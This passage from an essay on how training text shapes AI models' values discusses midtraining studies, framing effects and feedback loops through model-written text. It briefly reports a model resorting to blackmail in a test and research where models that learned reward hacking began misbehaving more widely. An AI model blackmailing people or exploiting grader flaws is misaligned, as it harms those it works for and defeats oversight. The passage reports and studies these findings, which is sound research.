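| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The second column of figures matters most because a model could not answer those questions by repeating a choice from a matching story. The good examples still had a large effect on those questions, while the bad ones had none.

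Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same further training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model that had read bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one. Perhaps the bad behaviour was easier to train away once the model had learned it clearly. The questions were all multiple-choice, so they tested how the models answered rather than how they would act.

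Larger models seem to be open to the same influence. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic thinks that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test mainly because of internet text that portrays AI as evil. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports that training on similar dilemmas improved behaviour on that test but not on others, while training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs brought wider improvements. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical later training could learn different values, depending on which description of their intended values they had first been trained on.

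*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether these effects last. Some studies found that they survive later training, while another found that they tend to disappear when developers train a model to reason.

The result most like Taylor's envy case concerns reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that models which learned to do this also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers trained a model on documents that broke the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. A plausible explanation is that a model which classes its own conduct as cheating goes on to behave like a cheat. The wider misbehaviour therefore depended on how the conduct was described,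 not only on the conduct itself. But the researchers supplied the model's description, whereas the envious woman found hers by trying to understand herself.

### When a phrase comes back

Anthropic deliberately uses Claude's writing to train later versions of Claude. Models' writing can also end up in training data without anyone planning it, because people publish text that models wrote and repeat its phrases in their own writing, and developers train the next models on that text.

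A small preference can grow this way. Suppose 60% of people who write about low pay say that nobody who works full time should be poor, and 40% say that nobody should be poor. Models write a fifth of all new text on the subject and always use the more common phrase. That phrase then appears in 68% of new text (0.8 × 60 + 20). If people go on to use the two phrases in the proportions they have just read, its share rises to about 74% in the next round (0.8 × 68 + 20). Nobody has argued that people who can't work should be left out, but the principle that includes them has become less common. The numbers are invented, and real writers don't copy so mechanically.

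On a designative theory, the danger is that a later model will mistake an earlier model's habit for public opinion. People's values would be the same as before, and a good survey could find them. An expressive theorist would also worry that the habit could change people's values, since the sentences a person is likely to hear may help settle what she values. The survey would then find the new values.

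Dmitry Kobak and colleagues examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and found a sudden rise in words such as "delves" and "underscores" after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. They estimated that at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024 had been processed with a language model. Much of the rise may come from text the models generated, so Hiromu Yakura and colleagues looked at recorded talks. They found that speakers had also begun to use some words typical of ChatGPT more often.

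Most of these words have little to do with values. "Meticulous", which Yakura and colleagues studied, is an exception, since people usually use it to praise careful work. But an academic who says "meticulous" where she used to say "careful" probably admires the same work as before. These studies counted words, and showing a change in what people care about would require a different kind of evidence.

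### Six hundred lives and a hot stove

The designative theorist's best examples are health, safety and freedom from pain. People's choices about these can change with the wording even when the value apparently doesn't. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Some participants read that one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72% of them preferred the certain option. Others read the same options described as 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and only 22% of them preferred the certain option.

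By the logistic formula, the difference between the scores changed by about 2.2, more than twice as much as in the example of the brother. It would be absurd to conclude that the second group cared less about the 200 survivors. An expressive theorist could reasonably reply that caring about lives doesn't tell people whether to gamble with them, and that the wording settled whether they would. Even then, the wording wouldn't have changed how much they cared about lives.

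People also give some evidence of their values without stating them. For *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat casually with a chatbot for a month, mostly about their days rather than their principles. They then used a model to predict the participants' answers to a standard questionnaire about values. Overall, the predictions matched the answers moderately well, though the model overestimated how much people valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. The researchers chose the questionnaire partly because the values it covers stay relatively stable through a person's life.

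Behaviour can show what someone values without words. A man who snatches his hand from a hot stove shows that he minds pain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone can't rule out strange explanations, such as that he loves pain and is very bad at getting it. To learn his values, a system therefore needs some assumptions about what people are like, but it doesn't need him to say anything.

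The same assumptions help much less with a man who works every weekend because, as Edelman and colleagues point out, he may be ambitious or giving in to pressure from others. A system would probably have to ask him which, as with the man who left no tip. It can treat a patient's wish to be free of pain as settled before it asks where the pain is. But if it suggests the word "ambition" to the man who works weekends and he accepts, the system may have supplied part of the value it then records as his.
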